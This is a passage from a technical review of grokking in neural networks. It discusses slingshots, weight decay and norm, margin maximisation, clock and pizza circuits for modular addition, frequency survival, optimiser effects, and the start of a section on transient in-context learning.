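Prieto and colleagues suggested that slingshots may help networks generalise by preventing complete collapse. They also proposed that collapse might trigger slingshots by shrinking Adam's running averages, but left the question open. Liu, Cao and colleagues supply evidence that collapse causes slingshots. Both ideas can be true, because a spike that raises the loss to the level of random guessing also restores the gradients for the correct answers. A slingshot can therefore be a numerical artefact and still restart learning, which could be why test accuracy rose with each spike in their modular division run.

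A comparison by Barron and colleagues gives some support to this combined view. They trained transformers on addition modulo 31 with five versions of the loss and a weight decay of 1. The table shows average test accuracy over three to five seeds.

| Loss | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, float32 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Standard, float64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
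| Corrected, float32 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Gradients forced to sum to zero, float32 | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| StableMax, float32 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

At ε = 10⁻¹², the standard float32 loss produced slingshots and 96.4% accuracy. Forcing the gradients to sum to zero removed the slingshots, but accuracy dropped to 48.9%. That method gives the correct logit only 1/31 of the gradient it should receive, and the margin stalled. The corrected loss also produced no slingshots but reached 99.6% accuracy. In these networks, slingshots seem to have compensated for a missing gradient, and restoring that gradient worked at least as well.

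All these networks had weight decay, while the claim that grokking requires slingshots is about training without it. The closest evidence comes from the networks that Barron and colleagues trained on a² + b² without weight decay. Test accuracy kept rising with the corrected loss but fell sharply after a slingshot with the standard loss. On a³ + b, a slingshot also cut accuracy from 60% to 21%. The improvement with the corrected loss didn't require slingshots. But test accuracy was already around 60% when the margin reached the threshold, at about step 1,250 on a² + b², so these runs don't show whether a network with chance-level accuracy would eventually generalise without slingshots.

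Results from the float64 runs without weight decay are mixed. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, the extra precision let test accuracy rise further on larger training sets but didn't produce grokking when the training set was 40% of the table. Liu, Cao and colleagues don't say whether their float64 runs generalised. A direct test would be to train the division transformer of Thilak and colleagues for 500,000 steps without weight decay, using the corrected loss. If test accuracy still rose from chance to 100%, slingshots would be unnecessary even in the setting where researchers first linked them to grokking.

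## Is weight decay or a falling norm necessary for grokking?

The explanations disagree most sharply about what moves a network away from a memorising solution. Arguments on this point often mix three claims:

1. Grokking requires explicit weight decay.
2. Grokking requires the parameter norm to fall.
3. Grokking requires some preference, whatever its source, for solutions that need less norm per unit of logit.

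Varma and colleagues' theory uses weight decay, but its central idea depends only on the third claim. A network could grok without weight decay, while its norm rises, and still favour the more efficient circuit.

### Delayed generalisation without weight decay

Power and colleagues and Thilak and colleagues both saw grokking without weight decay, but they trained with Adam, and slingshots or rounding errors could have contributed. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, avoided these complications by using plain gradient descent on the full training set, no regularisation, and a squared-error loss with a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others. The network had one layer of hidden units, each of which squared its input. With 49% of the table as training data, it fitted the training set first and test accuracy jumped later. Grokking didn't require regularisation or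 an adaptive optimiser, though both made it happen sooner and with less data.

Gromov suggests that at some point the network can lower its training loss further only by learning the right features. With squared error, the training loss can keep pushing the network towards a better solution even after training accuracy is perfect. If the output is 0.4 for the right answer, whose target is 1, and at most 0.3 for any other, the network classifies the example correctly but still has a squared error of 0.36 on the right answer alone.

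*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* works this idea out in a model simple enough to solve. Each input has a core feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a small number ε, and d random features that have nothing to do with the label. The output is

f = uvx + w · z

where x is the core feature, z holds the random features, and u, v and w are the weights. The model generalises when the core coefficient θ = εuv is large compared with the length of w.

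With 400 training examples, 360 random features can remove about 90% of the squared error, which is enough to classify nearly every training example correctly. The remaining error makes θ grow, but slowly, because the signal is weak and u and v start small, so test accuracy rises late even with no weight decay.

Weight decay λ changes where θ settles. Its final value is 1 − β, or zero if β is above 1, where

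β = λ / (ε(1 − d/n))

and n is the number of training examples. The table applies the model's large-sample formulas to ε = 0.01 and an illustrative starting θ of 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Weight decay | Final θ | Final test accuracy | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | about 4,300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 99.9% | about 5,200 |
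| 0.00015 | 0.85 | 97% | about 6,200 |
| 0.0002 | 0.80 | 91% | never |
| 0.001 | 0 | 50% | never |

Weight decay lengthens the delay here, and too much of it keeps the model from reaching the target. The simulations in *Statistical Vignettes* agree with the formulas. At a weight decay of 0.001, the model never reached 95%, but it did when the signal was ten times stronger.

These results depend on having fewer random features than examples. With more random features than examples, they can fit every label exactly, which leaves no training error to strengthen the core feature, and the model doesn't generalise. Networks that learn modular arithmetic may be able to memorise their training data completely. The model shows that grokking doesn't always need weight decay, but it doesn't explain what would make a network generalise after it has memorised the data and has no training error left.

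### Grokking with zero training loss

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking in a system whose training loss is zero throughout. Their recursive feature machine is a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. It repeats three steps:

1. Solve directly for a predictor that fits the training data exactly.
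2. Measure which directions in the input affect the predictions most, by averaging the outer products of the predictor's gradients over the training examples.
3. Use the square root of the resulting matrix to redefine similarity, and fit again.

No step uses gradient descent or weight decay. On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy and test loss stayed almost constant for the first eight iterations, and then test accuracy rose sharply to 100%.

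The similarity measure explains both the failure and the success. At first, with the quadratic kernel, two pairs of numbers have a similarity of 4 if they are identical, 1 if they share one number in the same position, and 0 otherwise. The pair (4, 4) therefore gives no direct information about (3, 5), although both add to 8. The final matrix contains blocks whose entries depend only on the difference between row and column. For two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) with no number in common in the same position, the similarity becomes

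(constant + c(a′ − b) + c(a − b′))²

where c is a learned list of values. The differences a′ − b and a − b′ are equal exactly when the two pairs have the same sum. Squaring then makes such pairs more similar on average than pairs with different sums.

The structure builds up gradually while test accuracy is flat. Mallinar and colleagues also gave ordinary kernel machines random matrices with this structure, and the machines learned modular arithmetic easily without any iterations. The delay in their experiment therefore comes from learning features.

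Recursive feature machines show that grokking doesn't generally require explicit weight decay. They have no set of weights that shrinks gradually, so a falling parameter norm can't explain their grokking either. But they don't rule out a role for a preference for low norm. The exact solution in the first step has the smallest norm, as the kernel measures it, of all functions that fit the data, which is a standard result about kernel methods. This preference is present from the first iteration, when test accuracy is near zero, so it can't explain the delay by itself.

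### Generalisation with a rising norm

When Prieto and colleagues trained networks with StableMax, the networks grokked while their weight norm rose substantially. In Gromov's experiments, the norms of the weight matrices also did not fall, and began to grow when grokking started. A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking, though it is common in runs with weight decay.

Rising norms are compatible with the efficiency idea. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits by c³, and that the memorising circuit needs a norm of 2 for a margin of 1, while the generalising circuit needs a norm of 1. A memorising network with a margin of 8 has a norm of 4. If the network switches to the generalising circuit and its margin grows to 1,000, its norm rises to 10, even though the generalising circuit needs only half the norm for any given margin.

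The model in *Statistical Vignettes* is harder to reconcile with the efficiency idea. For ε = 0.01, its formulas imply that the random features need a squared norm of about 9 to remove 90% of the training error. The core feature removes all of it but needs a squared norm of at least 200. The model still reaches the generalising solution, despite its larger norm, because memorising can't remove all the training error. This comparison is an inference from the formulas, but it means the third claim can't hold for every case of grokking. At most, it applies where memorising can fit the training data as well as generalising does.

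A preference for low norm also doesn't guarantee good test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task with 32 training examples on which a network reached 100% test accuracy. With further training under weight decay, its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". The low-norm solution in that network relies on few input features, which suited their sparse task but not this one.

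### Efficiency and the normalised margin

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, because networks can grok without weight decay. They speculate that gradient descent also has a bias towards the generalising circuit, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this bias and the effect of weight decay. If so, networks would grok more slowly with weaker weight decay, but could still grok without it.

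Gradient descent does have a suitable bias. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks whose outputs scale as c^L when all the weights scale by c. For such a network, the normalised margin is

smallest margin on the training set / (parameter norm)^L

Multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change this ratio. Lyu and Li proved that once the cross-entropy loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the ratio increases as training continues, even without weight decay.

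If a circuit needs a norm of P for a margin of 1, its normalised margin is 1/P^L. With L = 3, circuits that need norms of 1 and 2 have normalised margins of 1 and 1/8, so the more efficient circuit also has the larger normalised margin. This link between efficiency and normalised margin is an inference from the definitions, and it is only approximate because efficiency concerns the correct logit alone.

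In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2024) assumed that training ends at the maximum margin and derived the weights that a two-layer network would learn for modular addition. These weights are Fourier features, the same kind of waves that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer.

A short calculation for a network like Gromov's shows why waves do well. A hidden unit receives u(a) + v(b), squares it, multiplies the result by w(c) and adds it to the output for answer c. If the values of w average zero, the unit's average contribution to the correct answer's lead, taken over the whole table, is proportional to the average of

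u(a) v(b) w(a + b)

The Fourier transform turns this average into a sum over frequencies. Each term multiplies the strengths of u, v and w at one frequency. For fixed total strengths, the sum is largest when all three are concentrated at the same frequency. Splitting each evenly between two frequencies gives 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 71% of the maximum. Units with different frequencies can then combine to cancel the scores of wrong answers.

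This calculation uses the whole addition table. On a small training set, a memorising solution may have the larger margin, as the efficiency theory predicts below the critical dataset size.

### Gaps in the argument from margins

Increasing the margin doesn't necessarily take the network from memorising to generalising. The theorem guarantees convergence only to a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions), which may not have the largest margin overall.

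An example with two circuits that share no weights shows how this could matter. If a circuit's weights have length r, its logit is (r/P)³ for L = 3. Gradient descent without weight decay then increases r at a relative rate proportional to r/P³. With P = 1 for the generalising circuit and P = 2 for the memorising one, the relative rates are proportional to r_gen and r_mem/8. The generalising circuit catches up only if r_gen is more than r_mem/8, so its logit must already be more than 1/64 of the memorising circuit's. Below that threshold, it falls further behind even though it is more efficient. Real circuits share weights, so the 1/64 threshold may not apply to them, but the example shows that the bias can preserve memorisation.

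The theorem also assumes gradient descent on cross-entropy or a similar loss. It therefore doesn't cover Gromov's experiments, which use squared error, or establish which solution Adam approaches. Liu, Cao and colleagues point out that many demonstrations of grokking without regularisation use squared error.

### The estimate of 10¹⁰⁰ steps

Even where the theorem applies, the margin grows extremely slowly. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10¹⁰⁰ steps from Lyu and colleagues, but the original result is different and, in one respect, more extreme.

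Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it fitted the training set within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped at around 10 million. They then removed weight decay and divided the learning rate by the current loss, so the learning rate grew as the loss shrank. Test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% as the sum of the learning rates, their measure of training length, went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

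The figure of 10¹⁰⁰ is the accumulated learning rate, not the number of steps, at which test accuracy started to rise. At a constant learning rate of 0.002, reaching it would take about 5 × 10¹⁰² steps. Complete generalisation would require an accumulated learning rate of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰² steps.

The delay is so long because the gradient that raises the margin m shrinks roughly as e^(−m), which makes m grow roughly as the logarithm of training time. Each increase of 2.3 in m takes ten times as long as the one before. By this estimate, which ignores the growth of the weights, m reaches about 230 at a time of 10¹⁰⁰.

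Rounding would stop an ordinary run long before that, even in float64.

Adam partly offsets the shrinking gradient, but apparently not enough. Even at its largest multiplier of 100,000, a million steps add up to a total learning rate of no more than 10¹¹. If the transformer of Power and colleagues needed anything like 10¹⁰⁰, slow margin growth can't explain why it generalised within a million steps. The comparison is rough, because Adam also changes the direction of each step and the two networks are different. Even so, the reply of Varma and colleagues lacks a bias known to act fast enough.

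Noise could lead to generalisation faster. Lyu and colleagues discuss a sparse regression task in which plain gradient descent reaches zero training loss but generalises badly. Adding random noise to the labels at every step keeps the weights moving among solutions that fit the data, and they drift towards flatter solutions that generalise. This takes on the order of 1/η² steps at learning rate η, or about a million steps when η is 0.001.

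The network in this example has an output of the form

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂ + …

Its squared gradient with respect to the weights is 4x₁²(u₁² + v₁²) + 4x₂²(u₂² + v₂²) + …. When the inputs all have about the same average size, this squared gradient, averaged over the training set, is nearly proportional to the squared norm of the weights. Seeking flat solutions is then almost the same as seeking low-norm ones, which fits the third claim. But the grokking experiments had no such label noise, and the noise from random batches fades as every example's loss approaches zero.

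### Experiments that would separate the claims

It is still unknown whether explicit weight decay is necessary for grokking when a network has memorised its training data with cross-entropy loss and its test accuracy is near chance. Training the division transformer of Thilak and colleagues with the corrected loss would test this.

To test whether the norm has to fall, researchers could rescale the weights after every step so that the norm follows a rising schedule. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the rescaling would change the size of the logits but not the network's answers. If test accuracy still rose long after the network had fitted its training set, a falling norm would be unnecessary in that network too. Training at a fixed norm is a weaker test because it nearly removed the delay in Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's experiments.

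The simplest way to test the third claim is to measure the normalised margin during grokking without weight decay. Gromov's network is convenient for this because its outputs scale exactly as c³ when its weights are multiplied by c. If efficiency matters, the normalised margin should be higher after grokking than when the network had only memorised the training set. A fall would be strong evidence against the claim, but a rise would be weaker evidence for it, since a network that learns better features for some other reason might also become more efficient.

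A more demanding experiment would change the norm the general rule needs without changing the rule. In the model from *Statistical Vignettes*, lowering ε does this, because u and v must grow to compensate. Researchers could build a network that can memorise its training set completely, then vary the strength of the predictive input until the general rule needs more norm than memorising. If training favours the more efficient solution, late generalisation should disappear near the point where the two norms are equal. In Gromov's explanation, the outcome depends instead on how much training error memorising leaves. Changing the number of uninformative inputs would change that error, so testing combinations of input strength and number of uninformative inputs could distinguish the two explanations.

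## Which generalising circuit a network settles into

A task can have several generalising circuits, and the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues also applies to competition among them. It predicts that the most efficient circuit ends up with all the weight, or at least the largest share. Modular addition is a convenient test of this because researchers have found different circuits in networks that all reach 100% test accuracy.

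### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some networks used the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Others used a method they call the pizza:

1. Place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, as the clock does.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points. Its coordinates are
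 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2) and cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)
3. Double the angle of the midpoint by subtracting absolute values. This works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, with an error of at most 0.17.
4. Give each candidate answer c a score of approximately
 |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on the answer. The part of the disc closest to each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices. A midpoint may fall on either side of the centre, but doubling its angle gives the same result in both cases.

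With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the midpoint between the points for 3 and 5 is (−0.562, −0.271). It is 0.62 from the centre, at an angle of 205.7°. Doubling the angle gives 411.4°, or 51.4° after subtracting a full turn. This is the angle of 1, which is 3 + 5 modulo 7.

The clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, and attention can do this. The pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which ReLU units provide, since |x| is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its weakness is that the score shrinks when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre. Other frequencies can compensate, as the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| shows for modulus 7:

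| Distance between a and b | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.75 |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors depended on a − b.

### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues use two measures to tell pizzas from clocks. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. In a pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the gradients are nearly identical. In a clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the gradients are less similar. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs.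 It is low in a pizza, where the difference largely determines the logit.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

In the pizza network, with single circles isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

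To see what determines whether a network learns the clock or the pizza method, Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention. They called the proportion of ordinary attention the attention rate and varied it from 0 to 1. One-layer transformers of width 128 learned the pizza method at low rates and the clock method at high rates. When the researchers also varied the width from 32 to 512, the boundary between the methods was almost a straight line, with wider networks needing a higher attention rate to learn the clock method. They suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

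This comparison leaves out most of Zhong and colleagues' networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met a strict test for circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas implement the same general strategy. They model the input to a first-layer neuron as

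cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

where s and t are constants, and its effect on the logit for c as a multiple of cos(w(c − s − t)). The neuron responds most when a is near s and b is near t on its circle, and it then favours answers near s + t. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer.

The paper compares this strategy to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A frequency that divides the modulus sorts numbers into exact remainder classes, but other frequencies produce groups with blurred edges, so the paper calls the strategy the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

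The paper also estimates how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network adds m waves of equal strength with randomly chosen frequencies. The right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times larger needs only eight. The number of frequencies in trained networks likewise grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

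Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the distinction more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza, and collected the inputs to all the neurons tuned to a given frequency. In a true clock these inputs should trace a circle, because they depend only on a + b. In both networks they filled a disc instead, as the midpoints of a pizza do, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. Neurons in the clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as typical of pizzas.

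Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measure the signal entering the first layer of neurons, while Zhong and colleagues measure the logits and how they respond to the embeddings. Two networks can match on the first measurement and still differ on the others, so the disc doesn't explain away the gap between 0.17 and 0.85. But the disc does undermine the claim that the clock network has already added the angles by the time the signal leaves attention.

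Whether networks learn a single algorithm also depends on how abstractly we describe the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues accept that networks can carry out the strategy they propose with different low-level circuits. They prove that any neuron whose input has the assumed wave form responds to these approximate groups, so the main evidence is that the inputs to real neurons have that form. In networks without attention, replacing every neuron's input with fitted waves left test accuracy at 100%. Transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. The low-level differences still matter for explaining which circuit a network settles into, because they determine how much norm each version requires.

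### Composing permutations

A similar dispute concerns permutation groups such as S5. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a method that works for any finite group. It represents each element g by a matrix R(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. A candidate c then gets the score

trace of R(a) R(b) R(c)⁻¹

which is highest when c is the product of a and b. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

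Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined networks trained on permutations in the same way and concluded instead that the networks sort permutations into cosets. These are equal-sized classes, such as all the permutations that move the first object to position 3. Suppose b moves the first object to position 3, and a moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5. Applying b and then a must move the first object to position 5, which leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers. Four such facts, each about a different object, identify the answer.

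The same weights can fit both accounts. A 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones can represent a permutation of five objects, with each entry recording whether a particular object goes to a particular position. Each entry is therefore a test for membership of a coset. Finding such matrices inside a network doesn't establish whether the network multiplies them in full or uses individual entries as tests.

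*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts missed part of the internal structure, and combines them. It tests the combined description by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network with less computation than running the network on every input. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks where they failed did not fit the combined description.

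Chughtai and colleagues also found that the representations a given network learned, and the order in which it learned them, were arbitrary. They could describe the family of possible circuits but not predict which one a training run would produce.

### Which frequencies survive

In modular addition, generalising circuits differ in which frequencies they use. A random embedding contains all frequencies at roughly similar strength, but a trained network usually relies on a few. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied this selection in networks with two hidden layers and found that three to five frequencies typically survived.

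Researchers measured a frequency's signal as the squared size of its Fourier component in the embedding. For each of ten starting embeddings, they trained 50 networks that differed in their other starting weights and in their training data. A frequency's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived. They then changed the signal of one frequency before training. The frequency almost always survived when they raised its signal far above the others, and rarely survived when they lowered it far below them. This is good evidence that a frequency's initial signal affects whether it survives, and doesn't merely correlate with survival.

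Initial strength alone does not determine which frequencies survive, however. When only two frequencies started with an appreciable signal, the stronger one always survived, but some networks revived a frequency that had started near zero instead of using the weaker of the two. Frequencies whose signal shrank least in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier using initial signal and early growth identified which frequencies survived with 83.8% accuracy. This may be little or no improvement on predicting that none survives, which would be right 83 to 90% of the time for the 29 frequencies available with modulus 59, unless the test contained equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

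*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives a similar rule for competition inside a single neuron. A neuron computes the sum correctly only if the phase of its output wave (the position of the peak) equals the sum of the phases of its two input waves. If all frequencies start with equal strength, the one whose phases come closest to meeting this condition comes to dominate the neuron. The paper compares this to a lottery whose tickets are the random starting weights.

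The number of surviving frequencies depends strongly on the architecture. Ding and colleagues found that more survive when the modulus or the embedding is larger. The recurrent networks in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), which read their input one symbol at a time, ended with six to eight frequencies, whether they trained on 30% or 70% of the table. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency, but that adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. They say they do not know why.

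### What weight decay and the optimiser change

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay in two-layer networks as setting a threshold that a frequency must cross to survive. Competition and random initial differences determine which frequencies cross it. Stronger decay should then leave fewer frequencies.

Weight decay can have a different effect after grokking. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes three transformers that had learned addition modulo 53 perfectly by epoch 800. At epoch 900 each was copied, and training continued with a weight decay of 1 in one copy and none in the other. The compact mechanism extracted from the networks did not grow in the copies trained without decay, which suggests that weight decay caused its growth in the others. This growth would fit the efficiency theory if spreading the calculation over more frequencies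 reduces the weight norm, and the maximum-margin solution for a simple network does use all the frequencies. The growth also means that the number of frequencies counted soon after grokking may not be final.

Most work on optimisers has measured how quickly networks grok. Muon is a recent optimiser that splits the update to a weight matrix into independent directions and takes an equally large step in each. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit et al., 2025) reports that networks grokked after 103 epochs on average with Muon and 153 with AdamW.

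Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, asked whether the resulting network also differs. When a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97 grokked, the largest factor by which a weight matrix could stretch its input was 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. Muon's embedding also had nearly equal strength at all frequencies, while AdamW's was concentrated in a few. Wang's concentration scores were 0.022 for Muon and 0.085 for AdamW. If these are sums of squared shares, the usual definition, they correspond to about 45 and 12 equally strong frequencies out of 48.

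Wang concludes that Muon reaches a different solution, and rules out that its embedding had hardly moved, since the change was about 99% of the embedding's original size with both optimisers. But an embedding that simply shrank almost to zero would also change by about 100%, and it would keep its random, even spectrum. The network could still use such an embedding. Ding and colleagues showed that later layers can read a perfect circle of any frequency from random values when the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers, and Wang's had 128 dimensions for 97 numbers. The even spectrum therefore doesn't show how many frequencies the rest of the network used.

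Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, looked at neurons instead. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31 and measured the length aⱼ of each first-layer neuron's outgoing weights. The effective number of neurons is

(a₁ + a₂ + …)² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

which equals 256 if all the lengths are the same. All the training methods that led to grokking produced the same Fourier algorithm, but Adam used only about 154 effective neurons. Muon and six other optimisers gave similarly concentrated circuits, at 47 to 61% of the layer. Only Nero, which rescales the gradient separately for each neuron, used nearly all of them.

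The circuit became concentrated because these networks used weight decay in the form of an L2 penalty, which shrank neurons whose gradients were too weak to oppose it. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron a gradient of the same length, the effective number of neurons rose from 154 to 254, and test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Applying the same change to a network that had already grokked spread the circuit out within 300 epochs. In a transformer trained with AdamW and no decay on its normalisation weights, the circuit was spread over the equivalent of 91% of the neurons without this change, so concentration is not a general feature of grokking.

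The choice of optimiser can therefore change a network's final circuit as well as how fast it learns. The circuit in turn affects how quickly the network learns another task. After learning addition, the concentrated networks took 640 epochs to learn subtraction, and the spread-out ones took 1,540. Much of the advantage came from neurons that the addition circuit barely used.

### How well efficiency predicts the outcome

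For a prime modulus p, efficiency can't explain why a network learns one particular frequency rather than another. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant, modulo p, preserves addition but turns one frequency into another. Relabelling the symbols in this way can turn a circuit for frequency 14 into a circuit for frequency 1 with exactly the same norm. The only differences between frequencies come from the random training set and the starting weights, which fits the strong effect of initial signal that Ding and colleagues found. A composite modulus breaks this symmetry, and McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66.

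Some combinations of frequencies are more efficient than others. Modulo 11, two equally strong waves with frequencies 1 and 3 put the right answer 1.30 ahead of the best wrong one, while frequencies 1 and 2 give a lead of 0.74. If efficiency affects which frequencies a network settles on, trained networks should have efficient combinations more often than they would if each frequency were selected independently by its initial strength. Researchers could test this by examining the key frequencies of a few hundred trained networks.

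Sager and colleagues found that equalising the gradients changed the parameter norm and the margin by only a few percent but added 100 effective neurons to the circuit. The two circuits were about equally efficient, and the training method determined which one the network learned.

Nobody appears to have measured how much norm a clock and a pizza need to produce the same logits. The pizza produces smaller logits from waves of equal strength, but it may need less norm because it avoids multiplication. Networks shift towards clocks as attention gets stronger. This could be because attention reduces the norm that multiplication needs, or because it makes the clock quicker to learn. Training each type of circuit at several attention rates and comparing norms at equal margins would help to separate these explanations.

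The closest existing measurements come from Varma and colleagues, who found that norms varied widely among generalising networks and tentatively attributed this to key frequencies. Their guess about the semi-grokking plateaus requires networks to replace one generalising circuit with a more efficient one late in training. Ding and colleagues saw most frequencies die out and a few survive, but they chose strong weight decay to make their networks grok quickly. Sager and colleagues found that circuits kept the same effective size for 200,000 epochs when the training method stayed the same. The best-studied semi-grokking run stayed on its plateau for 10 million epochs, so neither result rules out a late replacement. Comparing copies of the network saved before and after each rise in accuracy in such a run would show whether its key frequencies changed and whether the new circuit needed less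 norm.

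## Does the competition between circuits occur in larger models?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single small task with an exact rule. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had to enlarge the starting weights and shrink the training set to produce grokking outside arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect circuits, efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic models too. But they attribute the sharp jump in test accuracy to the lack of circuits between the memorising and generalising ones, which they consider a special feature of algorithmic tasks.

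### Why natural data may smooth out the jump

In modular addition, a half-built rotation circuit is of little use, but a language model can use rules at every level of generality. A model choosing between "is" and "are" can memorise that "are" often follows "dogs", then learn that "are" often follows words ending in s, and then learn to find the subject, which gives the right answer even in "the keys to the cabinet are". Each rule works on more unseen sentences than the one before, so even if efficiency drove each replacement, test accuracy would rise in small steps.

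A language model also needs many abilities at once. Varma and colleagues expect the circuits behind abilities such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic to differ widely in efficiency and learning speed. Even if each ability appeared suddenly, average accuracy could rise smoothly. For example, 100 equally important abilities might each jump from 0 to 100% accuracy at different times, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1,000 and 1,000,000 training steps. Average accuracy would then rise by about 33 percentage points with each tenfold increase in steps.

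Efficiency is harder to define for language models. The theory compares the parameter norms that circuits need to produce equal logits when each circuit fits the training set perfectly. In language, the same words can have different continuations, so no circuit predicts perfectly, and larger logits eventually stop reducing the loss. If one word follows a certain context 70% of the time and another 30%, the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when their logits differ by 0.85. Doubling that gap raises the loss to 0.68. Weight decay would still favour a low-norm way of producing the best gap, but ever-larger logits wouldn't keep reducing the training loss unless the model saw the same text often enough to memorise it.

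Varma and colleagues add that parameter norm is only one constraint on training. Circuits in a large model also compete for limited space in its internal representations and can interfere with one another. A circuit that would win on norm alone might therefore lose.

### In-context learning that fades

A transformer can often pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a case where this ability competes with recalling answers stored in the weights.

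A 12-layer transformer was trained on images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images per class. Each input contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore find a matching image in the input and copy its label, or ignore the examples and recall the label from its weights.

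Two tests separated these strategies. The first randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes in each input, so stored labels were useless and guessing gave 50% accuracy. In the second, the input contained no example of the class the model had to label, so the model had to rely on its weights.

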